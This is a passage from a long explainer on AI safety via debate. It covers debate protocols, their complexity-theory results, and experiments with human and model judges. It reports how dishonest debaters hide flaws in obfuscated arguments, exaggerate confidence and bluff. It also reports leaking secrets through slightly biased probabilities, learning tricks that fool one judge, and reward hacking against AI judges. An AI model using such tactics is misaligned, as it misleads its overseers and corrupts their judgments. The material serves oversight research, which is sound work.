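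A liar can also mislead with claims that are all true, so another rule change lets debaters argue about which answer the claims support overall. Liars can exaggerate their confidence too. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time. The team therefore switched to a score based on the logarithms of the stated probabilities. Alice then gains 0.02 points on Bob when the statement is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so on average she does better by saying 98%.

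### Questions for an earlier copy

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, a debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air in one part of the argument and only the ice in another. Each part looked fine by itself, so a judge who saw only one wouldn't notice the switch.

The same trick works with prime numbers. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose Alice says there are five, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob attacks the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he attacks the second, she lists 5 and 7.

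The team's remedy was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of Alice at the moment she makes her claims, and Bob can question that copy later without revealing which count he wants to attack. He asks which half the number 5 belongs to. If the copy names one half, he attacks the count for the other. If it says both, he attacks the addition, because Alice has counted 5 twice. If it answers at random, he asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

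The idea came from a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Nobody can copy a person, so human debaters had to replay the debate from an earlier point or bring in a teammate who had read only the earlier part.

In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. Such a proof can have something like 2ⁿ steps for a question n symbols long. In the PSPACE proof, Alice has to state everything in a computer's memory, so the memory has to be small enough to fit into the debate. With cross-examination, she can commit to a far longer story without writing it down, because Bob can ask an earlier copy of her about any detail. Barnes and Christiano took the extension to NEXP as a sign that debate could settle any question that has an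 argument whose individual steps a person could follow, even if nobody could ever read the whole argument.

### A flaw that neither side can find

But all of these rules assume that Bob knows where the flaw is, and the team found that a liar can often hide its location from him.

In a debate about RSA-2048, whose two prime factors are unknown, Alice claims that the number is prime. One of its factors must lie below its square root, so she only has to claim that there is no factor in that range. She splits the range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob can run a standard test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. He knows that one of Alice's two claims is false and has to guess which. After ten halvings, only one of 1,024 parts contains the factor, and if all are equally likely, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having picked it.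 About a thousand more halvings would remain before the judge could check a single number. In the debate about the primes below 16, Bob could count each half himself, so he always knew which half to challenge.

Alice can also make Bob's complaint about his own proof that the test works, saying that it has a mistake somewhere and that she can't find it either. Any step the judge checks in Bob's argument will be right, but a step checked in Alice's will almost always be right too.

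Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed. Bob could explain that a mistake in a fairly short proof, unlike the factors of a huge number, would be easy to find. They are more worried about false arguments that look ordinary, and give a recipe for making them. Alice picks a claim related to her answer that is about 50% likely to be true, as far as anyone knows. She argues that the claim is true and that it implies her answer. Because her answer is false, exactly one of these two statements is false in formal logic. She supports each statement in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 statements with one error among them.

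The team thought it could build such arguments for every physics question it had been studying. The honest arguments didn't look very different from these. Two of them had already reached around 30 statements each with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement for the honest side to win. Still, this is weak evidence. Barnes told Filan that the team had made and looked over a number of these arguments but had not shown in a robust experiment that the trick works.

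If it does work, we could trust an argument only if it is short or stays correct despite a few errors. Debaters limited to polynomial time could then establish only answers to questions in the complexity class MA, which have proofs short enough to write out and check if the checker may also toss coins. Most computer scientists think MA is no larger than NP, the class that a single model and a checker can already handle without debate, so in the worst case the opponent adds very little.

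Some knowledge doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because the rule worked on millions of training examples, none of which the model can recall. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well it did on each half of the data, then on each quarter, and so on. Barnes thought it unreasonable to ask this of a debater and concluded that debate would need another method alongside it.

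### Writing the whole argument out

One way to stop Alice from hiding a flaw is to make her write out all her reasoning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* takes this approach and proves that the honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. It also proves that the number of human judgments stays fixed however long the argument gets. For example, a model could draft a legal contract of any length together with the full reasoning behind it, and a person would only need to look at the part that the other model disputes.

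The protocol also has to work when people don't always give the same answer. For each step, Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes", and a random number then determines the answer. To stop Alice from picking convenient random numbers, each side asks a separate copy of the other for a number, and the protocol adds the two and keeps only the part after the decimal point. If either number is truly random, so is the result. Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks one of Alice's probabilities is wrong, and people then answer that one question many times.

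The number of answers the judge needs doesn't grow, but it may still be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints the protocol with its constants. Suppose small errors don't grow, so that if every probability is off by up to 1%, the final result changes by at most 1%. The judge must then detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, which takes about 20 million answers by the paper's formula. Constants in such proofs are usually looser than necessary, so a real system might need far fewer.

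A more serious limit is that Alice must be able to produce an argument in which a person could check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far longer than the reasoning the model actually used. If its length grows with the square of the length of the model's reasoning, 1,000 steps become a million, and if it grows with the cube, they become a billion. Alice may then be unable to write the argument out even though she is right. She can only outline it and fill in the parts Bob asks about, which again leaves the problem that Bob may not know what to ask.

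### Asking for estimates instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras returned to the outline approach in 2025. According to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the problem is that a liar can, with little effort, force the honest side to solve an intractable problem. In the new version, called prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's subclaims is to be true, rather than having to find the flaw, and Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. If neither of them knows which of the 1,024 parts contains the factor, Bob can doubt all of them a little, and Alice has no better information to correct him with.

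This would be unfair to an honest Alice whose argument has 1,024 steps that all have to be right. Bob could doubt each step by a tenth of a percent, and together those doubts would defeat her conclusion. The proof therefore covers only questions that Alice can split in a stable way, so that small errors in the subclaims don't change the answer.

Li and colleagues list two further weaknesses. The guarantee holds only on average, so the debaters may still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, possibly in a complicated way. Some reply beats each way of lying, but no single reply beats them all, so a Bob in training would have to keep adapting to Alice's current strategy.

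### Catching a lie by chance

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same stable questions without these two weaknesses. It works like this:

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Her answers must add up to her claim under a rule that everybody accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses at once.
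3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to split and defend that one in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the subclaim that is left. Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

The sensitivity, ρ, is the solution to a small optimisation problem. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of errors large enough to overturn Alice's conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest total that allows this:

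ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over B is at least 1 for every set B of errors that would overturn the conclusion.

If Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ / ρ and Alice's conclusion is false, he picks one of her errors with probability at least 1/ρ.

In Li and colleagues' example of the published papers, suppose Alice says that two thirds of them support a claim that needs a majority. If there is no majority, she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random pick from her two thirds has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her. This makes the sensitivity 4. The table gives the figures for 99 papers, where a majority is 50.

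| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Errors she must have made if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking an error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | at least 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | at least 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | at least 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | at least 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | at least 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

Now suppose Alice has to support her view of each paper with 99 further subclaims, and each of those with 99 more. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. A single run follows one path and asks a person one question. If the sensitivity is at most 4 at every level, a run catches a false claim with a probability of at least (1/4)³ = 1/64. After 293 runs, Alice's chance of escaping is below 1%. Bob only has to understand how her statements fit together, not which of them are false, so hiding the flaw from him no longer helps Alice.

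An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim she might have to defend, so one caught lie is enough to decide against her. But this rule doesn't allow for human error. If people make random mistakes on 1% of the leaf questions, an honest Alice has only about a 5% chance of getting through all 293 runs. To allow for these mistakes, the judge would have to compare the number of failures with the number expected from human error alone, which takes many more runs.

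### Honest arguments that the rule excludes

If Alice says only 50 of the 99 papers support her claim, the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, she loses before Bob checks any papers. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a conclusion that depends on every one of 50 fuzzy human judgments deserves suspicion anyway.

But Alice also loses if exactly 50 papers support the claim and she is telling the truth. She would have to argue for it some other way. Arguments in which every step must hold do even worse, since their sensitivity equals the number of steps. A chain of four steps is within the limit, but a chain of 1,024 is far outside it, so the rule blocks Alice's lie about RSA-2048. It would also block a correct proof of that length, or a plan for a tunnel that works only if the drilling, the drainage and a hundred other things all work. Honesty is still the best strategy in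 such cases, but it may not be enough to win.

Could a cleverer protocol do better? Li and colleagues prove that none can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of d levels and every leaf asks a different question, then any method that gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

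(1 − 2ε) · ρᵈ

answers. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a 1% chance of error, that is 63. Roughly, if a method looks at fewer leaves, somebody could change the answers at leaves it probably didn't look at, so that the correct conclusion flips and the method doesn't notice. The limit holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole tree. It also counts the human answers that Bob predicts for himself, so it is a limit on the debaters' work as well as on people's time.

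To get past this limit, researchers would have to use information about how people judge, beyond the answers they give. Complexity theorists have powerful methods for checking a computation when they can read its code. Li and colleagues doubt that these methods carry over, because nobody can read the code for human judgment. Developers do have the code of a model they trained to imitate a judge, but a proof about that model would cover its mistakes as well. Li and colleagues also leave open whether Bob could benefit from Alice's computing power being limited too.

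### When the debaters don't know the judge

These protocols assume that the debaters can already predict what a person would say at a leaf. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, also from 2026, drops this assumption and makes learning central to the theory. In its model, the debaters face a series of questions. Alice proposes an answer to each, the two sides argue, and the judge's verdict is the only feedback they get. They know a set of standards that the judge might be applying and have to learn which one the judge is using. They never see the correct answers, but the researchers count how many of Alice's answers are wrong.

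In this model, the researchers construct cases in which debaters who only try to beat each other can't learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. This might happen if Bob has one objection that always wins. He then has no reason to try another, even when both sides would learn what the judge really cares about from the judge's reaction to it.

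But cooperation requires two debaters who already want to find the right answer, and Irving and colleagues didn't know how to reward that. The result shows that making debaters compete has a drawback, but it doesn't show how to avoid it.

A few mistakes by the judge can also lead to many more mistakes by the debaters. For any number d above 1, there are cases in which the best debaters make d mistakes if the judge is always right, but on the order of d × k if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus some smaller terms. If d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 100 out of 10,000 debates, the debaters might give about 1,000 wrong answers, so a 1% error rate in verdicts becomes about 10% in answers. The researchers constructed these as worst cases, and language models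 start out knowing a lot about how people judge, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

### Honest debaters who give too much away

Suppose Alice always wins with true statements. She can usually choose among several winning arguments, and her choice can reveal information to the judge. Imagine she has read the confidential bids for the city's transit system. She can argue for the first design on grounds of cost, ridership or safety. She could choose which true things to mention, and in what order, so that the judge can work out which company bid lowest.

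Holland and colleagues describe such a debater as maximising Φ + λΨ, where Φ is her success in the debate, Ψ is how much the judge's view of the debate reveals about a hidden fact, and λ is how much she cares about revealing it. If many arguments win, she can choose the one that reveals the most without reducing her success in the debate.

They work this out for the doubly-efficient protocol, where Alice has to state a probability at every step but the judge accepts small errors. She can shift each number slightly up or down depending on the secret and still win. Doubling the size of these shifts reveals about four times as much about the secret, and the total leak can grow in proportion to the number of steps, so even tiny shifts add up in a long debate. As a partial defence, Holland and colleagues let the other debater look for a consistent bias across recent steps. This limits the leak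 but doesn't eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

The debate reward gives Alice no reason to want this, so she would have to pick up the goal elsewhere in training. But debate would fail Hubinger's test for outer alignment even if the truth always won, because a debater could argue honestly and get a perfect score while leaking secrets.

### The same problems in amplification

Amplification also relies on splitting questions, and *Debate update* says obfuscated arguments might be an important limitation for both methods. In pure imitation, nobody builds such an argument on purpose, but H may unknowingly split a question into parts that M can't answer reliably. A tree with one wrong answer at the bottom looks the same from the top as a tree with none, and somebody would have to check the whole tree to tell the difference.

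Barnes told Filan that if convincing but wrong arguments are a problem at all, debate will have that problem, while amplification might have it but is more likely to avoid it by luck. That seems fair, since a debater, unlike an imitator, looks for the judge's weak spots. But pure imitation also has no opposing debater to look for mistakes.

Li and colleagues' measure of sensitivity is also useful here. If 66 of 99 papers really support a claim and H takes a majority vote, M can wrongly reject 16 of those 66 and H will still reach the right conclusion. But if H needs all 99 replies to be "yes", a single wrong "no" would mislead H. Developers could therefore tell H to prefer ways of splitting a question that tolerate a few errors, but H would have the same trouble as Alice with proofs and plans in which every part has to work.

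Ambiguity can cause problems even when no one is lying. A person deep in the tree who gets a question about "the iceberg" may read the phrase differently from the person who asked, and there is no cross-examination to reveal the difference. The people in the tree also can't check a rule of thumb that M learned from millions of examples they have never seen.

Leaks are less of a problem for the answers that M learns by imitation, because training pushes M towards the amplified human's words, whereas a debate's verdict only determines who won. But M also chooses what to tell H along the way, which affects what H says.

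## Do debates make judges more accurate?

A winning strategy for the honest debater is of little use if the judge still picks the other side. Most proofs about debate define the judge's answer to the last small question as correct. Researchers can't do that in experiments, so they use questions whose answers they already know and count how often people or weaker models get them right after a debate.

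### How to make a judge weaker than the debaters

Most early experiments hid information from the judge. In the usual version, two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and the judge sees only a question about it. The debaters can quote the story, and the judge knows that the quotes are genuine. Irving and colleagues chose to hide information in 2018 because models then were mostly weaker than people, so it was easy to give a debater more information than the judge but not better reasoning.

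In the other design, the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable, as when a small language model judges two large ones. This is closer to debate's intended use. For example, engineers reviewing an AI system's plan for a tunnel can read every page but have trouble telling whether the plan will work.

Researchers also need something to compare debate with. The simplest baseline is the judge answering alone. The most common one is consultancy, in which the judge can question a single adviser. As the adviser usually has to defend the wrong answer half the time, this is a very low bar. Suppose a judge believes the adviser 90% of the time, whatever it argues. The judge is then right in

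0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%

of cases. If the adviser could choose its answer and chose correctly 80% of the time, the same gullible judge would be right 74% of the time. Debate could therefore beat consultancy by 20 points and still be no better than an ordinary adviser. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone.

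### People judging unfamiliar claims

The most recent large test with human judges is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

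Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. They then chose between two specific statements, said how confident they were, read the debate and chose again. In the supersonic example, the true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it paid for research and gave up on the idea. The honest debater cited Concorde and the date of the ban. The dishonest debater replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

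| | Debate (92 people) | Single adviser (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The 16-point rise in accuracy after a debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple comparisons). But the judges started below 50%, so guessing again at random would probably have raised their accuracy. If 92 people guessed at random, they would also match or exceed the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% about one time in eleven.

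The judges' changes of mind are better evidence. After a debate, 35% of the people who had been wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who had been right. After hearing a single adviser, the two rates were about equal, at 41% and 44%, and people were left more confident. This is what you'd expect if having an opponent makes it harder to convince people of a lie. But the debate and adviser groups are small, and the nine-point gap in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance.

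The participants also had to take the debaters' word for everything, because they were instructed not to look anything up. A debater who could show the judge the text of the 1973 ban would presumably have done better. After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a different claim on the same technology, to see whether what they had learned carried over. These people answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing.

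### Weaker models judging the same claims

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, both with and without an instruction to hold a true or false general belief about the topic.

| Judge | No belief given | Belief given |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
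| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

The study's title overstates these results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly when it had no assigned belief, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when they had an assigned belief. But small open models did badly. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after it read a debate.

The difference between models and people is also partly due to what each already knew. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little. A person who has never heard of exascale computing can learn much more from one.

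### When the judge can see everything

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that most of the good results for debate come from hiding the text from the judge, which they call an artificial barrier. A debater who quotes the hidden text gives the judge missing facts, which is useful but doesn't show that the judge can tell good reasoning from bad.

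They tested debate without this advantage on three sets of very hard multiple-choice questions. GPQA covers graduate-level science, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate disciplines, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) covers over a hundred subjects. They kept the 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers, one of which was correct. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

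Their alternative to debate is called disagreement resolution. The two models look for the point on which their disagreement turns, and after each exchange either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion and decides. These are the judges' accuracies, averaged over both judges and two pairs of advisers:

| Method | GPQA | SuperGPQA | HLE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 24% | 17% | 17% | 19.6% |
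| Debate | 57% | 52% | 38% | 49.2% |
| Two separate advisers | 56% | 59% | 55% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 71% | 66% | 49% | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's own answer | 63% | 69% | 62% | 64.6% |

Choosing at random between the two proposed answers would have scored 50%, so debate's improvement over the judge alone is less impressive than it looks. On HLE, judges who read debates scored below 50%. They did better when they read two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, so in this setting the back-and-forth seems to have made judges less accurate.

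This result counts seriously against debate with weak judges but does little to support the alternative. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted what they agreed on in 605 cases out of 607. Its accuracy was therefore essentially that of the models' consensus, and trusting the stronger model would have worked slightly better. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models follow instructions and reason in good faith. Debate was designed for cases where nobody can assume that, and two dishonest models could easily agree on a falsehood.

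Each debater also defended an answer it had reached by itself, so the debaters weren't lying. On questions this hard, a model may be right without being able to explain why. When Jiang and colleagues used a stronger judge, GPT-4, the advantage over debate disappeared.

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything, but got better results for debate. Their tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles that require working out a hidden rule. A weaker model judged each solution after reading arguments from its proposer and a critic that was free to agree. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

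The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. If 75% of solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 75% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because it never catches a mistake. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. When one of them, gpt-oss-20B, heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what each side had said. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate these causes from the models' general ability.

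Argument after the critic's first statement made almost no difference. In the three successful pairs, 94% to 99% of verdicts were the same whether judges read the whole debate or only the proposer's solution and the critic's first statement. On the programming problems, a second independent adviser didn't provide the same benefit as the critic, so the benefit isn't just from more computation. But the benefit comes from a single criticism, not from the long exchanges that give debate its power in theory.

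### What the earlier experiments found

According to Carro and colleagues, debates did not help judges answer more accurately in two early experiments that Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022. The debates lasted one or two turns and were about long reading passages, which the judges didn't have full access to.

Julian Michael and colleagues hired members of New York University's debating team to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges were significantly more accurate after these debates than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues without an opponent, and that they needed less information to decide. More skilled debaters made debate work better and consultancy work worse. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser withheld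 relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) extended this to debates between language models. As the debaters became more persuasive, both human and AI judges became more accurate. In consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate. But Michael points out in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge believed its adviser about 90% of the time. Such a judge can't score much above 50% when the adviser has to lie half the time, so the comparison overstates debate's advantage.

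Kenton and colleagues then tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, as well as on questions about text hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task when the adviser's side was assigned at random. Compared with judges answering alone, debate improved accuracy on the hidden-text questions but not consistently on the others. Carro and colleagues report that debate in these experiments could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or when the judge and debaters were the same model.

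These findings conflict less than they seem to. When the judge can't read the story, the debaters provide facts the judge otherwise lacks, so even a mediocre judge can gain a lot. When the judge can read everything, debate helps only if a debater notices something the judge missed and the judge can confirm it. It therefore doesn't help a judge who is as good as the debaters, or one so much weaker that they can't tell which debater to believe. In the 2022 experiments, the debates may also have been too short for anyone to expose a bad argument.

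The choice of baseline explains much of the remaining variation in results. Nearly every study finds that judges are more accurate with debate than with an adviser who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. It has been much harder for debate to beat a judge who reads the material alone, or one helped by an adviser who argues for the answer it judges correct. This last comparison is the most relevant to whether debate would improve on today's training methods, because ordinary training doesn't instruct a model to defend wrong answers.

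### Judges who already believe the lie

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what they want to hear. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether you already accept its conclusion rather than by its quality. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may lose however well he argues. His argument may also rely on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

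The experiment with 92 human judges is somewhat reassuring, because debate didn't just push people further towards what they already thought. Among the 45 who began with the false general belief, the number who chose the right specific statement rose from 9 to 20, and among the 47 who began with the true one, it rose from 29 to 33. But neither increase is statistically significant by itself, and more than half of those who began with the false belief were still wrong at the end.

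It was also a mild test. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people have weak opinions, such as whether exascale computers exist. The debaters didn't know what the judge believed, whereas a debater trained to win would probably try to find out.

Some models behaved much more like the biased judge in the 2018 paper. Debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% when it was told to hold the false belief, and raised it from 91% to 93% when it was told to hold the true one. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20%. It is unclear how much we can learn about belief from these results, because the models were also told to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model that keeps its answer may just be playing the role it was given.

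Being confident of the truth may help people resist false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments in which a single AI system argued with people, without an opponent. True and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, but false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. However, people who said they were at least 90% sure of their first answer were wrong 45% of the time, so confidence was a poor guide to who knew the truth.

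Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Carro and colleagues tried this by sorting people who had read the same debate into groups of three after the fact. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% if more confident judges got more weight. This is close to the 61% expected from three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

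Another suggestion was to find out which questions people can't judge. Carro and colleagues found that answers given with a confidence of at least 85 after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all answers. This difference would be useful, but only 28% of answers were that confident.

### Replacing the human judge

In the original proposal, people judge only a small share of the debates and a model trained on their verdicts judges the rest. What this model learns depends on why the people were wrong, which an average doesn't reveal. Suppose human judges are right 57.5% of the time. This could happen in two ways:

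- They are right 57.5% of the time on every question.
- They are right 80% of the time on seven questions in ten and 5% of the time on the other three.

If the mistakes are spread evenly across questions, a learned judge could be more accurate than the people it learned from. The truth would win slightly more often on every question, and with enough verdicts the judge could learn to favour it each time. But if the mistakes are concentrated on three questions in ten, more data would only make the judge more confident in the wrong answers to those questions, and debaters would be rewarded for lying about those subjects. We can't tell from the human data which case is closer to the truth, because the 92 judges were spread over many different debates.

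Developers could instead use an existing language model as the judge, as most of these experiments do. This is cheaper, but the model would have its own flaws, such as summarising the critic's statements instead of checking them. Using more copies doesn't seem to fix this. Carro and colleagues found no significant gain from enlarging a panel from three model judges to seven. When they made three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 agree on an answer, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion did help when the seven judges were drawn at random from five different models, raising accuracy from 58% to 64%.

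Approving a bad answer would also do more damage than rejecting a good one. Elasky and colleagues point out that a wrong rejection only withholds a reward, while a wrong approval reinforces bad reasoning. This favours debate where it works, since in their three successful pairs the critic cut the rate of wrongly approved solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

They suggest that before using debate to assign rewards, developers should test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This is sensible and easy for programming problems, where running the code shows who was right. For the tunnel, developers would have to test the judge on easier projects whose outcomes they know, and hope that it is as careful with the hard ones.

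## What happens to models trained to win debates?

Most of the debaters in those experiments were existing models that had been told to argue but not rewarded for winning. A model trained to debate plays thousands of debates in front of the same judge and earns a reward whenever it persuades that judge. It will learn whatever wins, which could be clear argument or a trick that fools this particular judge.

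### Worries from before anyone had tried it

Irving and colleagues thought that training might cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to catch lies until lying wins debates again. One remedy is to train the debaters against a pool of their own earlier versions, as DeepMind did with the first version of its Go program, AlphaGo. Later versions of AlphaGo worked without a pool, but Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge.

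Even stable training only gets close to an equilibrium. "AI safety via debate" states the hope that debaters near the equilibrium would sometimes miss an argument but wouldn't try to mislead, but calls this "far from a solid argument".

Rewarding only wins could make debaters more likely to bluff. Suppose scores run from −1 to 1, a score above 0 wins, and Bob is behind. An honest argument would give him −0.1. A bluff has a 20% chance of giving him 0.1 and otherwise gives him −1. If only winning counts, he should bluff, because honesty is certain to lose. If his reward is the score itself, he should be honest, because honesty earns −0.1 and bluffing earns −0.78 on average. *AI safety via debate* suggests graded scores for this reason, though the judge then has to provide more information than who won.

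"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. It replies that ordinary reinforcement learning can already teach a model to fool whatever scores it, and that debate at least gives the judge an opponent who gains by exposing the deception. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, because as debaters train, the opponent has to get better at exposing tricks at least as fast as the other side gets better at inventing them.

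### Debaters who learned to quote

The first attempt to train debaters for this purpose, in 2023, didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael got a better result a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They gave two copies of a small model (8 billion parameters) a short story that the judge couldn't read. One copy had to defend the right answer to a question about the story, and the other had to defend a tempting wrong answer.

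The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had first trained on human verdicts to make it less easily misled. Before that training, the model agreed with a single adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was defending the right answer only half the time.

The debater began by learning from transcripts of debates between people and between copies of GPT-4. Then it practised against itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the software played out the rest of the debate from both. If the first speech left the judge with average confidence r₁ in the debater's side and the second with r₂, training taught the model to prefer the first with probability

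1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂))).

If the two confidences are 80% and 60%, this comes to about 80%. If they are 61% and 60%, it is only 52%, so the model learns little from such a small difference. Irving and colleagues had this kind of graded reward in mind.

After training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% at the start. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, even though the training reward never used the correct answers. The gain is small but very unlikely to be due to chance.

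Arnesen and his coauthors also trained a lone consultant. It also became more convincing, with the judge siding with it 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. After training, the debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant quoted about 70% less, though this trend was barely significant. Nearly all the quotes in the consultant's second speech repeated ones from its first.

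They then tested both models with GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained with. Versions of the debater that did well with the original judge also did well with GPT-4o, and the correlation was 0.98. For the consultant it was 0.51, so the consultant had apparently learned some tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained with. This is good evidence that training against an opponent changes what a model learns.

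The opponent's replies, however, seem to have contributed almost nothing. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 68% |
| One adviser for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both advisers together, neither having seen the other's case | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single adviser came from the judge hearing a case for both answers. Debates in which each side gave one speech, with no chance to reply, were as useful to the judge as debates with two speeches each. The theory of debate depends on refutation, but these debaters won mostly by presenting more evidence from a text the judge couldn't read.

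### Training with a critic on mathematics problems

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training on a harder case, where the judge sees everything and the main debater picks its own answer. Alice, the main debater, solves a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticises her solution, and a smaller model judges whether her answer is right. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model provides the reward instead of a person. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

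Alice and Bob are the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed and votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. They compared debate with training that left Bob out and with training that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

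| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
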